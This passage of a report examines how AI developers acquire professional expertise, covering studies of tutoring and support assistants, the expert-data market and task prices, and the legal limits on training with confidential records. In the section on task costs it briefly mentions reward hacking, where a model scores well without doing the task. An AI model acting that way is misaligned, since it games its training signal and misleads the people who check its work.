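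The experts could probably have said this themselves. Their framework already lists encouraging the student, though only as one of ten possible strategies, where a novice could easily overlook it. When GPT-4o used generic advice on handling wrong answers, taken from two university teaching websites, to write replies, it also did about as well overall as with the guidance from conversations. The guidance from conversations was more useful than the generic advice, by 0.40 and 0.60 points, and in a rerun with all 420 training conversations it scored higher overall too. But the interviewed experts' guidance had been nearly as useful. The study is good evidence that a model can write down expert practice from examples as well as careful interviewers can, with far less labour, but weaker evidence that the model found something the experts could not have told anyone.

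GPT-4o also wrote the guidance, wrote the replies in the first test and graded them, so it may have favoured its own style. To check this, eight experienced human tutors rated a total of 40 conversations. Their rankings correlated fairly well with GPT-4o's overall (0.71) but less well on usefulness (0.54). The main findings of the first test held when a model from another company did the grading, and again when two newer Claude models each carried out every step. With Claude 3 Haiku, a much weaker model, the experts' framework did better. Stronger models therefore seem better at extracting a skill from examples, and today's models are far stronger than GPT-4o. Nobody measured whether pupils learned more from the better-scoring replies.

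The setting also suited the method. The experts replied to the same few lines of chat that GPT-4o received, so little was missing from the record. A novice's reply to the same mistake accompanied each expert reply, which showed what the expert did differently. Cho and colleagues name sales and negotiation as fields where expert behaviour is harder to observe and the result might not carry over.

### Customer support

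*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer-support workers, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software firm. The firm introduced an AI assistant mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. Workers got it at different times, so the researchers could compare each worker before and after getting it, and with colleagues who did not yet have it.

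The assistant ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The assistant's developer trained it further on past chats labelled by outcome, such as whether the worker solved the problem and how long it took. The developer gave extra weight to chats by top performers, without asking them to explain what they did. The assistant suggested replies in real time, and workers ignored most of them.

With the assistant, workers resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. The least skilled fifth gained 36%, while the most skilled saw no significant change. New workers with the assistant performed as well after two months as those without it did after more than six.

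This is the pattern to expect if the assistant spreads the habits of the best workers, who gain little because they already have them. Two other findings support this explanation. After the rollout, low-skilled workers began to write more like high-skilled ones. The similarity score between the two groups' writing rose from 0.55 to 0.61, where 1 means identical in meaning. When technical faults switched the assistant off, workers who had been following its suggestions closely still handled chats faster than they had before they got it, which suggests that they had learnt something lasting.

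But besides passing on habits, the assistant linked to the firm's technical documents, which are explicit knowledge, and improved the workers' English. The study does not separate these effects, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the evidence of converging text "only suggestive", since customers may have begun asking about different things. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a randomised experiment at the online retailer Alibaba, in which the lowest-rated support workers again gained the most in customer ratings. This strengthens the finding that the weakest workers benefit most but does not establish why, because they could gain the most from any competent assistant.

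The support study is weak evidence about professions such as law and medicine. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn against generalising from one tool in one firm and one occupation, where the product and the questions were fairly stable. The training material was also unusually good, a large store of typed chats by people doing the same job, each with a quick signal of whether it had gone well. By contrast, it may take years to learn whether a clause in a merger agreement mattered, and few deals are alike. Even in customer support, the assistant offered no suggestions on topics with too little training data.

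The assistant did not reach the level of the best workers either. The quality of their chats fell slightly when they had access to it, yet they followed its suggestions more and more. This worried the researchers because those chats are also used to train the assistant. If the best workers stop devising their own solutions, later versions will have fewer to learn from.

### What a recording can carry

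How far these results extend depends partly on the kind of tacit knowledge involved. Relational knowledge, which people leave unsaid for social reasons, is the most accessible of Collins's three kinds, and collecting it may not require recordings. For *How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs with Codified Human Expert Domain Knowledge?*, Ulan uulu, Kulyabin and colleagues (2026) interviewed two specialists for 60 to 90 minutes each, in a project at the engineering company Siemens, about charting the results of engineering simulations. The specialists stated clear rules, such as checking first whether the results have settled and drawing variables that have not settled as dashed lines. An agent given these rules scored 2.60 on average on a scale from 0 to 3, against 0.85 for a similar system without them. The paper describes some of this knowledge as tacit, but the specialists could state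 it when asked.

Somatic knowledge, the skill that lies in the body, shows in movement, which cameras and motion sensors can record well but not completely. Video of an operation shows where the surgeon's instrument went but not how strongly the tissue resisted, which may have guided her. Force sensors on the instrument would capture part of that resistance. By contrast, a radiologist and a model work from the same image, so the main cue is always in the data.

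Collins thought collective knowledge, which belongs to a community, was the hardest kind to capture. Lowney (2026) recounts in *The Rise of the Machine* that Collins once argued computers would never drive through traffic to a destination, because doing so takes social knowledge that no algorithm can contain. Driverless taxis now do this in several cities. However, developers could film as much traffic as they liked because it is a public activity.

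Some expert communities form their judgments in private. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse Where's the Intelligence?* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) discusses a study of gravitational-wave physicists who chose to ignore a fringe paper. They relied largely on tacit knowledge built up through conversation, mostly spoken, within closed groups of experts. Collins and Thorne argue that language models do not learn from such conversation. A model could notice years later that nobody had cited the paper, but it would not have that clue on the day the paper appeared.

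Their argument is more about where a model's data come from than about what a model can learn. If the physicists recorded and transcribed their meetings, much of the talk would become ordinary text. The remaining obstacles are the physicists' consent and the effort of recording, so the knowledge is as much guarded as tacit. Transcripts would still miss some of it, such as a colleague's reputation for carelessness that everyone present knows about and nobody mentions.

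### Local knowledge

Some knowledge is missing from general training data because it concerns one place. A law firm has its own ways of phrasing a warranty, one of its partners wants the conclusion in the first line, and a local judge dislikes long footnotes. People could write most of this down but rarely do, and it changes when the partner retires or a new judge arrives. No general training set can hold it all or stay up to date. An expert who moves to a new firm also has to learn it, over some months.

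An AI agent can acquire local knowledge after training if somebody supplies it as context, the material the model receives along with its task. In *Context Engineering*, the newsletter writer cpwalker links the difficulty of supplying it to the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that no central planner could gather the knowledge scattered among individuals. Making a firm's knowledge usable by AI and keeping it usable as things change both take money, effort and human judgment, cpwalker argues.

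In its Economic Index report of September 2025, Anthropic found signs of this difficulty in how businesses used its Claude models. It compared how much text customers supplied for different kinds of task with how much Claude wrote in response. Across tasks, 1% more input went with 0.38% more output, so a task with six times the input would have only about twice the output. Because customers pay for every word they send, they have little reason to send more than the task needs. Anthropic treated longer output as a rough sign of a more complex task, and concluded that access to information may constrain complex uses more than the model's ability does. Its example was a sales strategy for a major client, which may depend on customer records and on the unwritten knowledge of account executives and outside contacts.

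The finding is a correlation between the lengths of inputs and outputs, and does not measure the quality of the work. It fits the idea that missing context holds AI back, but long inputs might also go with long outputs for other reasons, such as the size of a software project. The figures also cover only tasks for which businesses already used Claude, and businesses may never have tried it on tasks where they could not get the necessary context.

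Weber and Taneja's system collects local knowledge during the work itself. The agent first only observes a professional, then drafts work for her to review, and it stores her corrections to guide later drafts. Each correction also rules out some mistaken account of how she works. In a small pilot, an AI judge gave the system's output an average score of 0.72 out of 1 when it could only look things up in the professional's materials, and 0.96 after a structured process had turned those materials into descriptions of her method and style. The pilot used 40 to 60 prompts for each version and no human ratings, so it illustrates the approach but doesn't establish how well it works. The corrections stay inside the organisation that produced them, so without an agreement to share them, what an agent learns in one firm does not improve the general model that other firms use.

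## Can AI companies simply buy the expertise?

AI companies already buy expert work on a large scale. At current prices, enough training tasks to cover one profession might cost about $100 million, far less than the largest companies spend on computing power. But money is less effective at securing the best specialists' time, and paying someone for work doesn't guarantee that they did it themselves.

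### Who sells expert work

Several companies recruit professionals and sell their work to AI developers. The best documented is Mercor, which three 19-year-olds founded in 2023 to match technology companies with engineers abroad. It switched to recruiting professionals who could produce training data after AI developers kept asking it for such people.

Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion in November 2026, its chief executive announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026). Its valuation a year earlier was $10 billion, according to *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026). Its financial documents, reported in The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, showed gross revenue of $614 million for the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from companies that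 make large general-purpose models. Gross revenue counts everything customers pay, and Mercor passes 60–70% of it on to its contractors, according to *Mercor*, by the investment-research firm Sacra. Sacra estimates that customers were spending at a rate of $3 billion a year by the end of October.

The other main sellers are also large:

- Surge AI had revenue of $1.4 billion in 2025 and has discussed raising money at a valuation of up to $30 billion, according to Moreau (2026), in *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI*.
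- Handshake began as a job site for college graduates. The Information reported that its AI-training business was bringing in nearly $1 billion a year before paying contractors, up from $550 million in January 2026.
- Scale AI dominated an earlier phase of the trade, with revenue of $870 million in 2024. OpenAI stopped using it after Meta, a competitor, invested $14.3 billion in it, according to TBPN Digest's *Bootstrapped Surge AI quietly surpassed Scale AI with $1B+ revenue* (2025).
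- Snorkel AI raised $350 million at a valuation of $3.5 billion in September 2026, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*.
- Turing, which also places software engineers, now sells RL environments alongside data that people have labelled, as do Mercor, Surge and Handshake.

These companies sell expert demonstrations, rubrics, grades for a model's answers, and RL environments. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 article from 凤凰网, describes the work of a writer called Katya on one such project. Several hundred people made up questions that users might ask a chatbot. For each question, they wrote an ideal answer and then a detailed list of what made it ideal. A task took several hours, and someone else then reviewed it.

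Advertised pay for AI training work varies widely. *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), from the job board AITraining.jobs, gave a median of $50 an hour on 5 December 2026, with most listings between $35 and $150. The site's *The AI Training Rate Card* showed rates for law, medicine and finance from $24 an hour at the lowest-paying platform to $300 at Surge. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that recruiters have offered civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour and specialists in condensed matter physics $170.

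These are advertised rates, and few people earn them full-time. Mercor says it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is about $133 each, or roughly an hour and a half of work a day at Sacra's average of just over $85 an hour.

### What one training task costs

The best evidence on prices comes from Barber and Denain, who in January 2026 published what they had learned from 18 people at startups that build RL environments, newer AI companies and leading AI companies. They consulted nine by call and nine in writing. Several agreed that a task, meaning one instruction and its grader, usually costs between $200 and $2,000. A few complex software tasks cost $20,000.

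The simulated workplace is a separate expense. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, while one interviewee gave a figure of around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product like the messaging program Slack. Hundreds of tasks can share one copy, so the cost per task may be small. Two founders independently said that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as deals that let the seller supply the same tasks to other AI companies.

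If two-thirds of the money reaches the experts, a company that spends $1,000 gets about eight hours of their time at $85 an hour, or a little over two at $300. Those hours have to cover inventing the case, assembling the documents, solving the problem, writing the rubric and having somebody check it all.

The interviewees worried more about quality control than about recruitment. One founder said that "finding the experts isn't that hard", but that managing them and controlling quality was. Another said that the company's revenue was limited only by the difficulty of producing more tasks at the required standard. A grader must resist reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task, and the task must be hard but possible. If a model fails or passes every attempt, it learns nothing. Several interviewees wanted a model to succeed in at least 2–3% of attempts.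 If it never succeeds, a second expert may have to solve the task without seeing the answer, to show that it is possible.

The group is small, and most of its members buy or sell the product. Their prices are nearly a year old, and the market has grown several times over. But the complaint about quality is credible, particularly from the sellers, who are admitting a weakness in their own product.

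### Why an expensive task may be the better buy

Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments, published an argument for paying more. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, started from the computing power, or compute, that a model uses while practising on a task:

- They expected one attempt to reach about 500,000 tokens within a year. At $15 per million tokens, then the price of using xAI's model Grok 4, an attempt costs $7.50.
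- With 64 attempts at the same task, the cost is $480.
- Developers reuse tasks in several training runs. With five uses, the total is $2,400.

A task that costs $100 to buy therefore costs $2,500 to buy and use, while a $1,000 task costs $3,400. The second task's price is ten times higher but its total cost is only 36% higher, so it is the better buy if the model learns at least 36% more from it. Erdil and colleagues predicted that AI companies would soon pay a few thousand dollars a task, and would replace crowds of low-paid contractors with full-time specialists who spend months on the work.

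Mechanize profits if customers believe this, and several of the inputs are guesses. The $15 is a retail price, and if running the model costs half that, the compute comes to $1,200 a task. Five months after the prediction, Barber and Denain's interviewees still mostly reported prices below $2,000. But the reasoning holds for a wide range of inputs, because spending less on the expert saves little as long as compute costs much more than the task.

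### What it would cost to cover a profession

Suppose that a profession involves 500 kinds of task, that a model needs 200 training tasks for each kind, and that each training task costs $1,000. The developer needs 100,000 training tasks, which cost

500 × 200 × $1,000 = $100 million

These inputs are illustrative, but 500 kinds is a fine-grained division of a profession. The standard American list of occupations has 18,797 tasks for 923 occupations, or about 20 each, according to Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*. To reach 500, an entry such as "negotiate contracts" would have to be split into about 25 kinds.

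Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on research and development compute in 2026, excluding the cost of serving customers. The $100 million is about 0.5% of that, and 2.4% of the $4.1 billion that the research group Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent on training in 2025. By September 2025, Anthropic had reportedly discussed putting over $1 billion into RL environments within a year, enough for ten professions at $100 million each.

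A hundred professions would cost $10 billion, or about half of OpenAI's projected compute for the year. Spread over five years, that falls to about a tenth. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Assumption | One profession | A hundred professions |
|---|---|---|
| Starting example | $100 million | $10 billion |
| $200 a task | $20 million | $2 billion |
| $2,000 a task | $200 million | $20 billion |
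| Exclusive rights at five times the price | $500 million | $50 billion |
| 50 training tasks of each kind | $25 million | $2.5 billion |
| 1,000 training tasks of each kind | $500 million | $50 billion |
| 100 kinds of task | $20 million | $2 billion |
| 2,000 kinds of task | $400 million | $40 billion |

If every assumption except exclusivity takes its lowest value, covering a profession costs $1 million. If those assumptions all take their highest values, it costs $4 billion, and covering a hundred professions costs $400 billion. The example supports the claim that a large AI company can afford to cover a profession it cares about, but it does not show that covering every profession would be cheap.

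The price of a task is the best-established of the three inputs. How many tasks a model needs depends on how well its skills transfer between kinds of work, which researchers dispute. The corporate-law experiment that Mercor reported used fewer than 1,000 tasks, a hundredth of the number used here, and tripled an open model's score, though the score started low and the model still fell short of a lawyer. According to AI Engineer's profile of Surge, training in a simulated customer-support organisation also improved a model's results on outside tests. That is some evidence against Forethought's view that skills from RL transfer poorly. Professions also overlap, because lawyers, accountants and purchasing managers all read contracts, so training a model for a hundred professions should cost less than a hundred times as much as training it for one.

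Compute costs more than the experts do. At Mechanize's $2,400 a task, practising on the 100,000 tasks would cost $240 million. Doing the same for a hundred professions would cost $24 billion, more than OpenAI is projected to spend on research compute in 2026. But companies' budgets are growing. According to Sacra, Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, more than four times as much as in the same months of 2025, though that total includes the cost of serving customers.

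Developers need enough expert hours as well as enough money. At eight hours each, 100,000 tasks take 800,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for about 400 people. A country with hundreds of thousands of lawyers can easily supply 400 of them, but 400 surgeons would be most of a specialty with 500 practitioners worldwide, so a developer would have to accept far fewer tasks.

### The best specialists' time

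The people who do this work have time to spare. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, employees with a side job, and unemployed new graduates with advanced degrees. Many of them are good at their jobs, and laid-off professionals may be very experienced. But a leading merger lawyer is already busy with clients who pay several times $400 an hour, and her firm may forbid outside work.

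A developer could outbid her clients, but her time is limited. At $4,000 an hour, an eight-hour task would cost $32,000, and 1,000 such tasks would cost only $32 million but take 8,000 hours. If she could spare 100 hours a year, she would produce about 12 tasks, and raising the fee further would not add many.

Because of the demonstrator ceiling, this matters mainly to a developer that wants to reach the top of a profession by imitation. Such a developer can reserve the few great specialists for the work that takes them the least time, such as choosing the better of two drafts or correcting a rubric others wrote.

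### "Human" data that AI wrote

Some of what AI companies buy as human work may come from AI. One researcher asked Barber and Denain how a company could be sure that its contractors are "not just using LLMs". A contractor who is tired, or whose pay depends on the number of tasks finished, has a reason to let a chatbot write the model answer and the rubric.

A developer pays a tax lawyer because its model lacks something she knows. If she pastes in a chatbot's answer, the developer has paid expert rates for what models could already do, and its data still don't cover her skill. The chatbot's mistakes may also be hard to spot, because they look plausible to anyone who knows less tax law than she does.

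Banning experts from using AI would be crude, however. Interviewees thought that people need experience with the latest models to write good tasks, since otherwise they cannot tell what is difficult for a model. An expert who corrects an AI draft may produce more and better work than one who writes everything herself. The developer needs to know whether the expert's judgment went into the result, which is hard to determine from the finished text.

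Sellers respond with surveillance and more checking. Mercor required Katya to accept a background check and install monitoring software before she could start. These measures do not catch everything. Sacra cites reports in Forbes of manipulated bonus payments at Mercor and suspected North Korean contractors in its network, though Mercor says it recovered the money and customers lost nothing. *AI训练数据需求井喷 Snorkel AI估值3倍飙升至35亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网, reports that experts at Snorkel design the scenarios and rubrics while thousands of specialised AI models do much of the checking. That makes checking cheaper, but AI checkers seem least likely to catch errors in areas where models lack expertise.

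### Training a possible replacement

Katya was a freelance journalist and then worked in content marketing, until AI automated much of that work. She told the Chinese article's reporter that she had lost her job to ChatGPT, and that a company was now inviting her to train a model to do that job as badly as possible. She accepted because she needed rent money. She enjoyed the work and thought the pay was good, but nobody told her whose model she was training. The project stopped two days after she started, and a manager announced its cancellation a few days later. Her next offer came on a Sunday evening, and she had 45 minutes between signing the contract and the first meeting.

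The workers' complaint is therefore partly about working conditions and partly about what they are selling. A contractor is paid once for her hours, but the developer can use what the model learned from her indefinitely and in any number of copies, possibly in competition with her.

Foody describes the same trade as a new category of work, in which more than five million experts in Mercor's network earn money from what they know. He argues that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models improve, because each job will need its own agents, which people must teach and test. He expects people to work alongside agents and economic growth to create new uses for their skills. The contractors have also chosen the work, often at better rates than they could get elsewhere. Foody has an obvious interest in this view, and the five million are mostly sign-ups, since only about 30,000 of them, or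 0.6%, work in a typical week.

Still, so many sign-ups suggest that reluctance has not caused a general shortage. It might not cause one even if most experts expect to lose more income than they are paid for the training. Suppose a specialty has 10,000 lawyers, and a well-trained model would cut each one's income by $20,000 a year. A lawyer who turns down $10,000 to help train it will lose the $20,000 a year anyway if enough of her colleagues accept. It makes sense for her to take the money, although all 10,000 would be better off if everyone refused. Refusal is likely to hold back a model only where a handful of people have the skill, or where a union or professional body can organise a collective refusal.

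Employers who want a model to learn their own staff's judgment have fewer other sources for it. Bridgewater Associates, an investment firm, tested leading models on picking out news and documents relevant to its investment decisions, and they were right only about half the time. Improving the written instructions did not help. The firm then used its own experts and data to fine-tune a smaller model, which was right about 85% of the time. Financial Times columnist Sarah O'Connor describes this case in *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (The Straits Times, 2026) and compares such projects to Frederick Winslow Taylor's early twentieth-century attempt to extract factory workers' know-how by sending managers to watch them with stopwatches.

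Taylor used what his managers recorded to dictate how each worker did the job, and strikes followed. O'Connor thinks today's professionals are in a stronger position, because nobody can observe their judgment from outside and a firm needs their active help. In return, they might get better tools, more interesting work and higher pay, or they might find that the firm no longer needs them. She expects firms to struggle if their staff do not trust them. An outside developer that wants a firm's methods can also hire its former employees, which Sacra sees as part of Mercor's appeal to AI companies.

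## What keeps confidential and proprietary expert work out of training data?

The merger lawyer can work for an AI company, but she can't sell it her files, because they contain her clients' secrets and documents that the seller shared under a promise of confidentiality. Privacy law, professional duties, trade secrecy and copyright protect different parts of this material, and each has gaps. Together they keep raw patient and client records out of training data fairly well, but they do much less to keep out the skill people gained by working with those records.

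### Patient records

In the United States, hospitals, doctors and insurers must follow the privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). They may use identifiable records for treatment, billing and running their organisations without asking the patient, but they generally need the patient's written authorisation to sell them. A software supplier that handles records for a hospital must sign a contract limiting what it does with them, so it can't normally train its own products on them.

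The rule does not cover de-identified records. A hospital can de-identify records by deleting 18 kinds of identifier, including names, record numbers, most locations smaller than a state and all dates more exact than a year. It must also not know that the remaining information could identify someone. Alternatively, a statistical expert can certify that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. The hospital may then sell the records or let anyone train on them.

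Removing identifiers from medical records can also remove clinically useful information. If a patient developed a fever on 3 March, changed antibiotics on 5 March and recovered on 8 March, the stripped record shows only that all three happened in the same year. MIMIC, a widely used set of de-identified records from a Boston hospital, preserves the intervals by shifting all of a patient's dates by the same random amount. Free text is harder to de-identify, because a nurse's note may mention that the patient used to be the town's mayor. Patients with rare diseases are even harder to protect. A disease that affects one American in a million has about 340 patients, or seven per state, so the diagnosis, state, sex and year of birth may be enough to identify one person. De-identification therefore works worst for the uncommon cases where a model most needs examples.

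The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is stricter. It prohibits the processing of health data unless an exception applies, such as the patient's explicit consent or scientific research with legal safeguards. Data with names replaced by codes still counts as personal if whoever holds it could reasonably reconnect the codes to people. The EU's highest court accepted in 2025, however, that the same data may be anonymous for a recipient who can't reconnect them. European data protection authorities advised in 2024 that developers can't assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous, since people may be able to extract the data from it.

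The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation, will also let researchers and companies apply for permits to use health records, including for training algorithms. Its main rules on reusing records apply from 2029. Permit holders will work inside a secure computer system, so an AI company could learn from the records without possessing them. Patients will be able to opt out.

Recording professionals at work raises the same issues, because a doctor who volunteers to be recorded can't consent on behalf of her patients. Weber and Taneja, whose system learns by observing a professional, say that whoever installs such a system must establish a lawful basis for watching and the rights of the people observed before any observation starts.

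### Client files

A lawyer's duty of confidentiality covers everything she learns while representing a client, from any source, and it continues after the case ends. Attorney–client privilege, which is narrower, lets a client keep communications with the lawyer out of evidence, but the client can lose it if someone discloses them to an outsider. A law firm that gave its files to an AI company could therefore breach its duty and damage its clients' position in later lawsuits.

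In July 2024 the American Bar Association's ethics committee applied these duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. The committee worried that tools that learn from what users type could reveal one client's information in an answer to somebody else. It advised that a lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering information about the case into such a tool, and that a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. It also warned that information could leak within a firm when colleagues acting for other clients use the same tool. The opinion is advisory, and each state sets its own binding rules.

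Lawyers may still use a tool that does not learn from their inputs, once they have checked how its supplier handles the data. They may also discuss hypothetical cases if the listener is unlikely to work out who the client is. A lawyer hired by an AI company to write training tasks can therefore invent a merger as difficult as one she handled.

Permission to use real files is much harder to get, because several parties have an interest in each one. A merger file holds confidential material from the buyer, the seller, their banks and perhaps a major customer. If four parties had to agree, and each independently said yes half the time, a developer could use only one file in 16.

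### Trade secrets and non-disclosure agreements

Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A firm's negotiating playbook could qualify. Stealing the playbook is unlawful, and so is using a copy that somebody passed on in breach of a duty. But competitors may work out the same tactics independently, and an employee may take her general skill and experience to her next job. The US federal statute bars courts from stopping someone from taking a job merely because of what she knows.

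It is often hard to separate a secret from a skill. The fact that a particular bank always gives way in the third round of bidding is probably its adviser's secret, but a lawyer who watched that bank may also have learned to recognize when a bank is about to give way, which is a skill.

Non-disclosure agreements can cover information that would not count as a trade secret, but they bind only the people who signed them. An AI company that receives documents from a contractor has usually not signed one with the contractor's former employer. It can still be liable under trade secret law if it knew, or should have known, that the contractor had no right to share them.

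### Copyright and *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

Copyright protects the way an expert wrote something, but not the facts or ideas in it. It restricts training because developers copy works to train on them. In the United States, developers can argue that this copying is fair use. Courts decide by weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the developer copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

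The leading case on expert material concerns Westlaw, a legal research service owned by Thomson Reuters. Court opinions are in the public domain, but Westlaw's editors add headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in each opinion. Ross Intelligence, a startup, wanted to train an AI legal search tool on Westlaw's content. According to the law firm Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025), Thomson Reuters refused Ross a data licence. Ross then bought questions and answers that another company had distilled from the headnotes.

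Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020, and Ross closed soon afterwards. In September 2023 Judge Stephanos Bibas left most of the issues to a jury, but he changed his mind before the trial. In February 2025 he ruled that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that this was not fair use, the ABA Journal reported. He gave most weight to the effect on the market, because Ross meant its product to compete with Westlaw.

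Ross appealed. At the hearing in June 2026, the judges spent much of their time on whether Ross had built a substitute for Westlaw (Ritti and Whitford, 2026, *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability*). On 29 September the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the ruling, becoming the first American appeals court to decide whether AI training can be fair use, though it called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case" (Law360, *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*). On 2 December the court refused to rehear the case, and Ross's lawyers plan to take it to the Supreme Court (Faisal, 2026, *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court*).

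The ruling is controversial partly because there are a limited number of ways to state a point of law. Under the merger doctrine, copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in very few ways, since protecting the words would then protect the idea. Authors Alliance, a group that promotes wide access to knowledge, argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the judges misapplied this doctrine. If the group is right, a headnote that closely follows the court's own words should be free to use.

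People also disagree about what the ruling means for language models. The Third Circuit noted that the case did not involve generative AI, but copyright lawyers expect parties to test its reasoning in pending lawsuits almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Copyright owners hope the ruling will extend to generative AI, as Madigan (2026) argues for the Copyright Alliance, which represents them, in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. In June 2025, however, two federal judges in California found that training language models on books was fair use on the facts before them, although one held that building a library of pirated copies was not.

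Ross's tool competed directly with the work it was trained on, which a chatbot trained on novels usually does not do. The ruling therefore most threatens developers who train on material made for professionals, such as treatises, clinical reference works and annotated codes, and then sell a product to the same professionals. Even so, anyone can still learn the law from the original opinions and statutes. A publisher can add restrictions by contract, such as forbidding subscribers to train on anything they download, but the contract does not bind anyone else who finds the same opinions elsewhere.

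### Why firms refuse to share

Many firms would keep their records to themselves even if the law allowed them to share. According to Forethought, a company's data is often what sets it apart, and if it gives the data to an AI company, the resulting model will be available to everyone, including its competitors. Forethought describes refusal as the strong default today, and observes that the winning sales pitch for business AI is "we will never train on your data".

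Forethought nevertheless expects most firms to let AI companies train on their data eventually, partly because the companies could offer enough money. A model trained on a firm's data could create far more value across the economy than the firm could earn from the data alone. The AI company could pay more than the firm's expected future profits, perhaps in its own shares, and still profit. Forethought is describing a time when AI is far more capable than it is now, and grants that the gain from such deals is much smaller today.

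Firms that hold out for a higher price could prevent a deal for their records. Suppose ten specialist firms each expect future profits worth $100 million, and a model trained on all their records would be worth $3 billion to an AI company. The company could offer each firm $200 million, twice its expected profits, and keep $1 billion. But if the model needs all ten sets of records, every firm knows it can block the deal. If each demands $400 million, the total is $4 billion, more than the model is worth, and the deal fails. If any eight sets would do, the company can leave out a firm that asks too much. Holding out is therefore a serious problem mainly where records are unique, unlike routine commercial leases, which hundreds of firms have on file.

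Forethought's other reply, which it finds more convincing, is that the AI company can tune a model on one firm's data for that firm's exclusive use. The firm's advantage would then lie in its AI rather than its employees. Bridgewater's model for selecting investment documents is a similar case. Forethought accepts that learning would be slower than if many firms pooled their data.

Forethought also lists several reasons why such deals might fail. Some chief executives would refuse any offer because they want to keep running their own business, and others would hold out for more money. A firm might not trust the AI company to keep to an exclusive agreement. Employees might strongly resist a system meant to replace them, the law might delay some uses of customer data, and companies are often slow to adopt new technology. Forethought doubts the legal obstacles are serious and thinks competition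 would overcome the rest, because once one company in an industry has adopted AI, the others would struggle without it.

For professional firms, this is probably too optimistic about the law. A manufacturer can sell its own process data, but a law firm's most valuable records are about its clients, each of whom can refuse the sale and may gain nothing from it. Tuning a model for one firm avoids disclosure to competitors, but the model can still reveal one client's information to lawyers acting for that client's opponent, which was one of the ethics committee's concerns. Competition between firms gives a client no reason to accept that risk.

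### Buying the knowledge without the records

AI companies have several ways to get guarded expertise without obtaining the records themselves, and the simplest is to hire people who have left the firms that hold it. Forethought cites OpenAI's Project Mercury, which reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training demonstrations. A banker who builds a new spreadsheet for an invented company uses what she learned at her bank without disclosing any of its files.

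A riskier way is to ask contractors for work they have already done. Wired reported in January 2026 that OpenAI and Handshake were asking contractors to upload real documents and spreadsheets from current and past jobs, after removing confidential and personal information. Real work has details that people rarely think to invent. But contractors have to judge what their employers would consider confidential, and they have a financial reason to underestimate it. Deleting an airline's name from a restructuring plan also does little to hide its identity if only one airline was restructuring that year.

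Collecting confidential work in one place also makes it a target for hackers. Mercor lost Meta's business because of a data breach in spring 2026, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026). A company like Mercor works for several competing AI developers and holds contributions from thousands of professionals, so one breach can expose all of them. A hospital or law firm thinking of sharing its records has to weigh that risk.

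### Open substitutes for closed databases

Developers can sometimes replace a closed database with an open one. For American case law, the non-profit Free Law Project runs a free collection called CourtListener. About 200 programs download new opinions from court websites. These opinions lack the official page numbers that lawyers need for citations, so the project also scans the printed volumes (Palin, 2026, *Free Law Project Is Scanning America's Case Law*). By April 2026 it had scanned more than 200,000 pages, and it aimed to reach 2.5 million by the autumn.

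The printed volumes contain editorial additions that a publisher might claim to own, the problem Ross faced. The project built software that finds and removes them, leaving only the judges' words. Together with Harvard's earlier scanning effort, it also released a dataset of 8.3 million decisions suitable for machine learning, according to LLRX's *Is Better Case Law Data Fueling a Legal Research Boom?*.

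A dataset like this lacks the editors' headnotes, but a modern language model can write its own summary of an opinion. The expertise that Ross tried to buy around 2017 is therefore much easier to replace now. Open substitutes are possible here because courts publish their opinions, whereas a hospital's case conferences and a law firm's negotiation notes have no public version.

### Connecting a model without training it

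A firm can also give an AI agent its records as context, without adding them to the training data. A program searches the files for passages relevant to the task and passes them to the model. *KnowPilot*, by Xi, Nie and colleagues (2026), is an open-source example that selects the five passages most similar to each query. The system, including its model, can run on the firm's own computers, so the files need not leave the firm. The system also stores users' edits for later tasks. In tests on a public set of writing topics, its articles scored only slightly better than those from ordinary chat with the same models, so these results provide little evidence of how much private files would help.

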